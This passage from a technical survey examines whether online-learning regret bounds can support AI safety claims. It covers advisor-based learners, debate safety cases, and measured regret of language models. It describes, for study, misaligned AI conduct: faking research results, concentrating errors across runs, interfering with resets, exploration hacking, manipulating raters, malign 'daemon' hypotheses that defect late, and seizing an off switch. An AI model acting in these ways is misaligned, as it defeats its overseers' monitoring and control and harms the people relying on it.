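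The factors that multiply these rates are large. With 10 hypotheses, 2 actions, ε = 0.1 and reversible mistakes that lose about 10 rounds of reward, the bound on average regret falls to 10% only at a horizon of about 3 × 10^12 rounds (ignoring a constant). The number of requests is then on the order of 500,000. The theorem covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and the designer must set the algorithm's parameters for a particular horizon. Kosoy reports no experiments.

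### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

An agent in the real world rarely sees exactly the same state twice. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore allow infinitely many possible inputs and don't use a list of possible environments. The reward in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the rewards is the probability of avoiding it in every round. The agent never sees these probabilities and learns only by asking a mentor what to do.

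The paper first proves that occasional requests for help are not enough in general. If the number of requests grows more slowly than the number of time steps *T*, the agent can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that its mentor would certainly avoid. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action. Mistakes add very little risk near the edge of a section and slightly more in the middle, so similar inputs carry similar risks.

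Suppose there are 30,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 requests. The agent has to guess in at least 29,000 sections, and it is wrong about half the time. If each round with a wrong guess has, on average, a 1 in 120,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent has only about a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. That means a class with finite Littlestone dimension, or one with finite VC dimension if the inputs are smooth. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, improve the algorithm and extend it to agents whose actions change later states. In each round, the agent does the following:

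1. It uses Hedge to predict the mentor's action.
2. It measures the distance to the nearest stored state in which the mentor took that same action.
3. If the distance is greater than a threshold, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do and stores the state.
4. Otherwise, it takes the predicted action. It also asks at random in a small share of rounds to improve its predictions.

Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits how harmful each one can be. Suppose a single number describes each state and there are a million rounds. With a distance threshold of 0.001 and random requests in about 3% of rounds, the agent makes about 32 mistakes, each of which adds about 0.001 to the risk of catastrophe (ignoring constants and logarithms). Its total extra risk compared with the mentor is about 3%, and this tends to zero as the number of rounds grows.

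The same algorithm earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues compare the two on separate runs from the same starting state, so an agent that goes to hell while its mentor goes to heaven has a regret of *T* − 1. They prove that this regret is at most *T* + 1 times the extra risk of catastrophe that the algorithm allows in the worst case. If *n* numbers describe each state, both the regret and the number of requests grow roughly as

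$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

| Numbers per state | Regret or requests per round after a million rounds | Rounds until this falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 10 | 53% | 10^22 |

The table ignores constants and logarithms. With more than a few dimensions, the agent needs the mentor for most of any realistic run. It may also need far too much computing time, because it runs Hedge on a finite set of policies that approximates the whole class. For a VC dimension of 10 and a million rounds, the standard upper bound on the size of this set is about 10^76 policies.

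The guarantee compares the agent with its mentor, so it is weak if the mentor is mediocre. Kosoy's learner can come close to the optimal policy, but only if there are finitely many hypotheses and states.

### Pessimism about novelty

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent needs no measure of distance. It plans with a Bayesian prior over environments. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior allows for rewards as low as −*L*, so after a long period of good rewards the agent has little to gain from a novel plan and much to lose. If its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. At random times, the agent also lets a randomly chosen mentor act for a while, so that it can learn from mentors who do better.

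In all but about *T*^(2/3) of the first *T* rounds, the agent expects to do nearly as well as its best mentor would from the same position. Because both start from that position, the comparison doesn't penalize the agent for traps it has already fallen into. A separate theorem protects against traps that a short enough program can recognize, by guaranteeing that the agent's own planning never causes such an event before a mentor has caused it. The theorem doesn't cover harms that only long programs can recognize.

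The mentors also act often at first. With a planning horizon of 100 rounds and the theorem's settings, a mentor acts in about 70% of rounds near round one million, and in about 4% near round 10^12. If the prior covers all computable environments, as in AIXI, no computer can run the agent exactly.

### Recognizing an unfamiliar state

Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's action in one state would be nearly as safe in a similar state as the action the mentor would take there. Formally, replacing the mentor's action in state *s* with its action in state *s*′ changes the risk by at most a constant times the distance between the states. Without some assumption of this kind, their goal is impossible even for classes with finite VC dimension and smooth inputs.

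Whether the assumption holds depends on how the agent represents a state. A 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carries about the same risk as a 3 mm spot. If the risk rises sharply above 3 mm, a good representation must place the two sizes far apart. The agent doesn't need to know the whole representation, but it must measure the distance to stored states perfectly. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is a major open problem.

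An agent that can ask for help may still ask too late. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested asking for help in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent can learn to run to the end of a level instead of collecting the coin. The two behaviors differ only when the coin is somewhere else. Asking for help consistently improved the agent's performance, but methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask did so only after the agent had made mistakes. Further tests suggested that the internal state didn't represent the coin at all, so the agent couldn't notice that the coin had moved.

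### Advisors who are slow or absent

In all these models, the environment waits for the advisor's answer. Suppose a machine acts 100 times per second, so a million rounds take less than three hours. At the rate in the first row of the table, it would ask for help about three times per second. A human advisor couldn't answer that quickly, and waiting for an answer could itself be an irreversible mistake.

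*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can choose to do nothing, at no cost. If it acts, it follows a policy that works well on familiar inputs but can cause unlimited harm on unfamiliar ones. An agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. If all the inputs are too unfamiliar, no agent can have sublinear regret, because an agent can't safely find out whether acting is beneficial.

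One algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar inputs and stops acting where its data show harm. Its regret is sublinear if the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, although the bound gets exponentially worse as the number of dimensions increases. The result also requires that doing nothing is always safe. This might hold for a surgical robot that can pause, but it often fails for a car on a motorway.

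### Whether the advisor can recognize a trap

Kosoy's algorithm treats an action as safe if it is certain that the advisor might take that action. If the advisor makes a fatal choice even once, the learner may discard the true hypothesis, under which the advisor never makes such a choice, and later repeat the mistake. Kosoy has listed advisors with a small but constant error rate as future work.

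An advisor who is reliable alone may also be unreliable when working with a machine. After the machine has been acting for a while, the advisor doesn't know its plan and can't simply continue it. Taylor added that the machine may change the environment in ways the advisor doesn't understand. If it has started to build a nuclear reactor and the advisor knows nothing about reactors, we have no reason to expect the advisor's next action to be safe.

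Kosoy replied that the advisor could keep a "diary" of the reasons for each action, and the machine would learn to keep one too. A sensible advisor wouldn't build a reactor without first reading an explanation of how reactors work. The machine takes only actions that the advisor might take, so it wouldn't build one without writing such an explanation either. Taylor thought this amounted to requiring that the machine be transparent. Kosoy agreed to some extent, but saw an advantage in deriving transparency from the learning method instead of adding it by some other technique.

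The proposal has no formal analysis. It assumes that writing in the diary has no side effects, but an explanation can affect the world through the person who reads it. If a false explanation convinces the advisor, the advisor's approval no longer shows that the action is safe.

Taylor also asked whether the approach prevents a machine from using its own long-term predictions, since it can easily test only short-term ones. Kosoy answered that the machine could still make long-term predictions in general. But where traps make testing impossible, it has to rely on what it learned from the advisor, and therefore on human judgment.

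## Judging whether a regret bound supports a safety claim

Kosoy argues that regret bounds are a route to AI safety because a guarantee of high reward is also, to some extent, a guarantee of alignment if the reward measures what people want. A learner can have low regret for a reward that it never fully observes, for example by inferring a person's goals from their behavior. Otherwise, the designer would have to write down the correct reward first, and the argument would be of little use.

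For a bound against efficient policies, the argument needs four conditions:

- The reward in the bound reflects what people want.
- The losses reflect how bad each failure is, including irreversible failures.
- The comparison class contains a policy that is both safe and useful, and the learner can match it.
- The running system is the algorithm that the theorem describes.

### Rewards with a flaw

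Suppose users rate an assistant's answers from 0 to 1, and the comparison class includes an honest policy and a manipulative one. The honest policy gets ratings of 0.8, which is what its answers are worth. The manipulative policy gets ratings of 1 by flattering and misleading people, but its answers are worth only 0.2.

With 2.1 million programs of up to 20 bits and a million rounds, Hedge's regret bound is about 2,698. If a learner with this bound follows one of the two policies in each round, it loses 0.2 in ratings each time it chooses the honest one. The bound therefore guarantees that it is honest in at most 13,490 rounds, or 1.3% of the total, and exploits the flaw in the ratings in the rest. Its answers are worth at most about 208,000, compared with 800,000 for the honest policy.

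A larger comparison class strengthens the guarantee if the reward is right, but it is also more likely to contain a policy that exploits a flaw in the reward. If that policy manipulates users, removing it from the class would remove the guarantee of manipulation, but it wouldn't stop the learner from manipulating users in some other way.

Learning the reward from people's behavior avoids the need for ratings, but the behavior can be ambiguous. Kosoy gives the example of a person who declines to play chess against Garry Kasparov for $100. The person may expect to lose, may not want the money, or may object to the bet itself. An AI that could beat Kasparov can't tell from the refusal whether it should play on the person's behalf. Kosoy therefore assumed, in an early regret bound for learning from demonstrations, that the human takes the optimal action more often than any other.

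Kosoy's proposed improvement lets the human learn from the AI. Many people can recognize a good solution they couldn't have found, so the AI can offer advice and see which suggestions change what the person does. Some advice might manipulate the person, so the AI would also have to learn which advice is safe.

### How many failures a bound allows

Even with the right reward, the bound of 2,698 allows many failures. If each failure adds a loss of 1 and the best program never fails, the learner can fail about 2,698 times in a million rounds, or 0.27% of the time. That might be acceptable for a spam filter, but not for a system that controls a power grid.

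Giving catastrophes a much larger loss than ordinary mistakes would not solve this. Hedge's bound requires losses between 0 and 1, so if a catastrophe is 1,000 times worse than an ordinary mistake, their losses become 1 and 0.001. The bound depends only on the number of rounds and programs, so it is still 2,698 and still allows 2,698 catastrophes. It also no longer limits ordinary mistakes, since a million of them now add up to a loss of only 1,000.

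The bound guarantees fewer than one expected catastrophe only if it is below 1. With 2.1 million programs, Hedge's bound is already 2.7 after a single round. If some program on the list never fails, the halving method does much better, making at most 20 mistakes in total. But the learner would still have to survive up to 20 catastrophes to learn.

### Low-stakes decisions

A regret bound is much more useful if no single decision can do much damage. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defined this case in *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021). Let *U*ₜ(*y*) be the expected utility if the AI outputs *y* at step *t* and an aligned system makes every later decision. Let ρ be the largest difference in *U*ₜ that one output can make, and let *k* be the number of steps before the developer can retrain the system on new data. The goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with an aligned system,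 within

$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T})$$

Suppose *k* is 10 and the system makes a million decisions. If one decision can destroy at most a millionth of the value at stake, the bound is about 1% of that value, ignoring constants. If one decision can destroy a ten-thousandth, the bound is 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

Christiano derives the goal by replacing decisions one at a time. Start with a run in which an aligned system makes every decision, and let *y*ₜ\* be its output at step *t*. Then replace its first decision with the real system's, then its second, and so on. Each replacement lowers expected utility by *U*ₜ(*y*ₜ\*) − *U*ₜ(*y*ₜ), so the total shortfall is

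$$\sum_{t} \left[U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\right]$$

This is the regret of an online learner whose reward in each round is *U*ₜ. Because *U*ₜ includes the later effects of each decision, this regret avoids the weakness that ordinary regret usually has when actions change the future. But nobody can calculate *U*ₜ exactly, since the effects of a decision may not be visible for years. Christiano therefore requires only that the learner do as well as the aligned system in expectation, given what one can know at the time.

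The low-stakes assumption is demanding because it requires that AI systems can't corrupt their own training or seize resources before the developer retrains them. Training must also continue, because the guarantee doesn't cover a model that stops learning after deployment and then faces different inputs. Even low-stakes decisions can add up to a disaster. Christiano describes a world that deteriorates in thousands of small steps, none of which people understand well enough to correct.

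### The debate safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use this kind of bound in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside a company. It might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. To train it, the company has two AI systems debate whether an answer is correct, and a model of a human judge decides who wins. The safety case makes four claims:

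1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, in which neither could gain much by changing its policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
3. Training continues during deployment and keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

The developers keep the stakes low by running the agent in a data center with no outside connection. After a fixed period, such as 12 hours, the agent sends out a research paper and the developers reset the data center. They use the paper only if it passes several further debates.

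The judge makes mistakes, so the regret bound has an extra term:

$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T} + \rho \varepsilon' T)$$

With the earlier numbers and a 1% error rate, each term reaches about 1% of the value at stake after a million decisions. After 100 million, the first term reaches 10% and the second reaches 100%. The second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so average regret doesn't tend to zero. Further training of the same kind can't remove these errors, because the debates don't penalize them.

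The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions sabotage requires. Suppose it requires 30, and the agent takes 10,000 actions per run with an average error rate of 0.1%, or 10 errors per run. If the errors were independent, only about one run in four million would contain 30 or more. But an agent could concentrate its errors, making 30 in every third run and none in the others, and still average 10. An average error rate of 0.1% therefore doesn't rule out successful sabotage in a third of all runs.

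Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about each error and want an estimate of how the number of errors varies, as well as its average. They also point out that the argument fails if the agent can interfere with the resets or coordinate its errors across runs.

If a single error can cause unacceptable harm, the third and fourth claims fail. *Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists this as an open problem because online training gives only an average-case bound. One idea is to apply similar training to candidate actions before the system carries any out. Buhl and colleagues concluded in 2025 that their argument was not strong with the techniques then available.

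### Safe policies that the learner can't find

A regret bound does not support a safety claim if every policy in the comparison class is dangerous. Having a safe and useful policy in the class is not enough either, because an efficient learner may be unable to match it.

Suppose a system receives a million requests, and a pseudorandom function with a secret 128-bit key determines which half are dangerous. Answering a harmless request earns 1, answering a dangerous one earns −1 and refusing earns 0. A short program that contains the key earns about 500,000 without causing harm. An efficient learner can't distinguish the two kinds of request, so it earns about zero whether it answers everything or refuses everything.

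The system's regret is about 500,000 whether it answers or abstains, but only answering causes harm. A system with a safe default can therefore be safe despite high regret, though it would be useless. UK AISI asks whether a system could abstain from unsafe questions and still have bounded regret. No efficient learner could do so in this example, so proving that it's possible elsewhere would require assumptions about how hard the dangerous questions are to recognize.

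A less artificial computational gap can affect the debates themselves. In an obfuscated argument, a false conclusion follows from a long chain of steps, and neither debater can find the false step in a reasonable time, though an honest debater may know that the argument is wrong. Buhl and colleagues rely on a newer method, prover-estimator debate, to make such arguments a losing strategy. One debater breaks an answer into smaller claims, and the other estimates the probability that each is true. The method gives no answer if small changes in these probabilities would change the result. It was also unclear whether polynomial-time algorithms could play both roles.

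The safety case also separates whether good debaters exist, which a proof could establish, from whether training can find them. Buhl and colleagues have only weak evidence that it can, from games small enough to solve with a table. They are especially concerned about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. They therefore want evidence that the model isn't passing up substantial reward, which is a form of low regret. They add that such evidence is much less useful if the reward is wrong.

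Christiano warns that if a safe model is much harder to find than an unsafe one with the same abilities, training for performance is likely to produce the unsafe one. Anyone proposing an alignment method therefore has to explain why the safe model isn't much harder to find.

### Malign hypotheses

A learner that runs many programs may run some that are intelligent agents with goals of their own, which Kosoy calls daemons. A daemon could predict perfectly for 999,999 rounds to gain weight under Hedge, then give a harmful answer in the last round. If daemons hold half the weight at that point, the learner fails with probability 1/2. This adds only 0.5 to its regret, far less than the bound allows.

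Kosoy argues that a regret bound covering irreversible mistakes also protects against daemons that act through the AI's normal outputs. One of Kosoy's examples is based on Christiano's scenario in which a powerful being called Mu simulates the AI's surroundings. The simulation matches Earth until a critical moment, then rewards the AI for an action that would be harmful on Earth. If the AI thinks it is probably in the simulation, it may take that action.

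Delegation offers a defense. The two hypotheses imply different actions exactly when the choice matters, so the learner hands that choice to its advisor. The advisor acts as a person on Earth would, so the learner discards the Mu hypothesis.

The defense fails if the learner has already discarded the hypothesis that it is on Earth. Suppose it discards any hypothesis with a probability below 0.001, and its prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of description. If Mu's world takes ten fewer bits to describe than Earth, Mu starts out 1,024 times as likely. That puts Earth just below 0.001, so the learner never asks. Observations before the critical moment don't help because both hypotheses predict them equally well. Kosoy acknowledges that the attack can succeed if Mu is overwhelmingly more likely. One suggested remedy is to count the AI's own source code as a single unit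 of description, which could make Earth much easier to specify.

A regret bound also doesn't cover effects outside the system's intended outputs. A daemon might exploit a software bug to take over the computer, or send signals through physical side effects of the computation. Kosoy suggests running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but this would make the AI far slower. Another option is a formal proof that the software and hardware leak almost no information.

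### Byrnes's objection and the replies

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that a regret bound can't replace direct work on such failures. He gave the example of an AI that might seize control of its own off switch. On Kosoy's approach, seizing the switch would lose reward and the bound limits that loss, so the AI won't do it. Byrnes couldn't identify a specific flaw in this reasoning, but he suspected it hid the hard part of the problem.

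His objection is about how anyone would prove the bound. If learning algorithms of a certain kind tend to develop goals other than the reward they are trained on, a general regret bound for these algorithms would be false. A proof for one particular algorithm would have to show how it avoids this problem, so its designer would need to solve the problem first.

Byrnes tested this on a design Kosoy proposed in 2021. A human works on a task and regularly estimates the chances of success and failure. The AI learns to predict what the human will do and how the human will later judge the results. It then samples a few courses of action the human might take and follows the one with the best predicted outcome. If the human has at most a 1% chance of causing an irreversible failure in the next hour, choosing among five samples raises that limit to 5%. The AI can take over when the expected benefit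 outweighs the added risk.

Byrnes accepted that this design would be safe if the predictions were accurate and the AI could act only through its intended outputs. But to predict the results of original research, the AI would need to have the same ideas as the researcher and work out their consequences. Byrnes thought a program that only updates the probabilities of listed hypotheses could never do this. A capable system would have to choose what to think about and which ideas to develop, and it might then find that controlling its off switch helps it keep learning.

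Kosoy argued that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have vanishing average regret under some natural prior. Kosoy believed that this includes algorithms that train neural networks, although nobody yet knows the right prior or how fast the regret falls. If Kosoy is right, the theory covers capable systems. But a designer can't use a bound with an unknown prior and rate to work out how many failures to expect.

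Kosoy also described the approach as gradually weakening the assumptions. The first designs needed a human who usually acts optimally. Later ones needed a human who sometimes acts optimally and never enters a trap, and the 2021 design needs less than that.

Hedge is a partial counterexample to Byrnes's objection, because its proof holds whatever goals the programs on its list may have. But its bound allows thousands of failures, and it can't run all the programs of a useful length. The objection is stronger against the efficient, highly capable learners that a safety claim would have to cover, and nobody has proved a comparable bound for them.

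### Whether the theorems apply to trained neural networks

In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy said that deep learning lacks a good mathematical theory. Researchers understand some older methods, such as support vector machines, almost completely, but they can't even describe the set of hypotheses that neural networks learn in practice. Kosoy also doubted that a model trained to imitate people would stay aligned when it had to plan far beyond anything in its training data.

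Christiano expects gradient descent to have low regret in practice, even though the proof of low regret requires convex losses. He suggests comparing the system with the "best learnable model", the best one that gradient descent can find. This avoids some of the hardness results, but it makes the comparison class depend on the training method. The designer can't list the class's members or check that one of them is safe.

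It also matters which learner the theorem describes. Gradient descent changes the network's weights during training, but after deployment the weights often stay fixed and the model adapts only to the text in its context. A bound for the training process doesn't apply to this in-context adaptation.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, offer a theory of the second kind. They assume that the training text contains incomplete records of past losses, followed by the action that was best given the true losses. A model that learns to predict this text well must guess the best action from noisy information. Under further assumptions, its choices match those of Follow the Perturbed Leader, which has low regret. Park and colleagues call this explanation hypothetical, because companies don't publish how they train their models.

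They also propose training a model directly to minimize regret. They prove that this can produce a known low-regret algorithm in a network with a single layer of self-attention, the mechanism that lets language models relate different parts of a text. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends the method to swap regret, which measures how much a learner could have gained by consistently replacing one action with another. Both results are for networks far simpler than a modern language model. UK AISI lists guarantees for agents that can run on the largest available computers as an open problem.

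### Measured regret of language models

Researchers can also measure regret without a theorem. Park and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models a repeated choice, usually between two actions, and showed them each action's loss after every round. They compared each model's total loss with that of the best fixed action. In most tests, regret appeared to grow sublinearly.

Park and colleagues estimated the growth rate of regret by fitting a curve to the data. Over 500 rounds with uniformly random losses, GPT-4o's regret grew roughly as *t*^0.85, compared with *t*^0.52 for the algorithm Follow the Perturbed Leader. At these rates, ten times as many rounds would multiply GPT-4o's regret by about 7 and the algorithm's by about 3.3. Park and colleagues knew of no established way to confirm sublinear growth from a finite number of rounds. A model's regret could grow sublinearly for 500 rounds and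 linearly after that.

The models also failed some simple tests. GPT-4 detected the alternating pattern that defeats a follow-the-leader learner, but Park and colleagues could no longer rule out linear regret when the pattern was noisier. They also could not rule it out when the environment always gave the maximum loss to the action GPT-4 favored. Hedge has low regret even in that environment, because the comparison class contains only two fixed actions.

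Other tests show that a model's regret depends on how it reasons and keeps records. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Gemma2 27B had to try several options and learn which gave the highest reward. Its reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but in 58% of those cases it chose the best option it had tried so far instead of exploring. Reinforcement learning lowered the regret of smaller Gemma2 models.

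*Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (2026) reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3 predicted outcomes with the help of four experts. When it saw only the history, it did about as well as taking a majority vote or following the most recent winner. Its regret fell significantly when it could write itself a note after each round. The notes recorded how often each expert had been right, which is the information Hedge stores in its weights.

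Irrelevant words can also change the result. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) asked models to choose repeatedly among three options with different rewards. Some labels were random characters. Others were "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", either in the correct order or with the best and worst options swapped. The table compares the models' regret, as a share of the maximum possible, with that of UCB1, a standard algorithm that ignores labels.

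| Model | Random labels | Correct ranks | Swapped ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In a version of the task about recommending clothes, swapped ranks gave OLMo a regret of 1.00, meaning it chose the worst option every time. A developer who tested Qwen3 or OLMo only with accurate labels would have measured almost no regret and missed this failure.

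Stronger models do better on simple problems. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found no regret for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on basic statistical decisions when the models could reason first. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 made substantial errors. The decisions were based on a set of observations, so the result doesn't show how regret grows over many rounds. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) found that few papers combining language models and bandits give strong regret guarantees, especially for environments that change or react.

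### Why tests against a panel of competitors can't give an upper bound

Two fixed actions are easy to check completely, but nobody can run every efficient policy. A tester can only compare the system with a panel of selected competitors. Let Π be the full comparison class, *P* the panel, *C* the system's total loss and *C*(π) the loss of policy π. Since the panel is part of the class, its best member can't do better than the best member of the class, so

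$$C - \min_{\pi \in P} C(\pi) \;\le\; C - \min_{\pi \in \Pi} C(\pi)$$

The measured regret on the left side is a lower bound on the true regret on the right. A large measurement therefore shows that the system has high regret, but the true regret can still be high when the measurement is small.

Measured regret can be far lower than true regret. Suppose a system predicts a million bits from a pseudorandom function and is wrong 500,000 times. A tester compares it with a million programs that don't contain the key. Each is also wrong about half the time, and the luckiest makes about 2,400 fewer mistakes than the system, so the measured regret is about 2,400. The true regret is 500,000, because a program with the key makes no mistakes.

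If losses can't be negative, the system's regret is at most its own total loss, *C*, because no competitor can have a total loss below zero. A system that made 500 mistakes in a million rounds had a regret of at most 500 in those rounds against any class of competitors. This limit is useful only when the system makes few mistakes, and it doesn't apply to future rounds.

If actions change what happens next, the tester has to measure policy regret, which requires a separate run for each competing policy from the same starting point. This is possible in a simulator but rarely in the real world.
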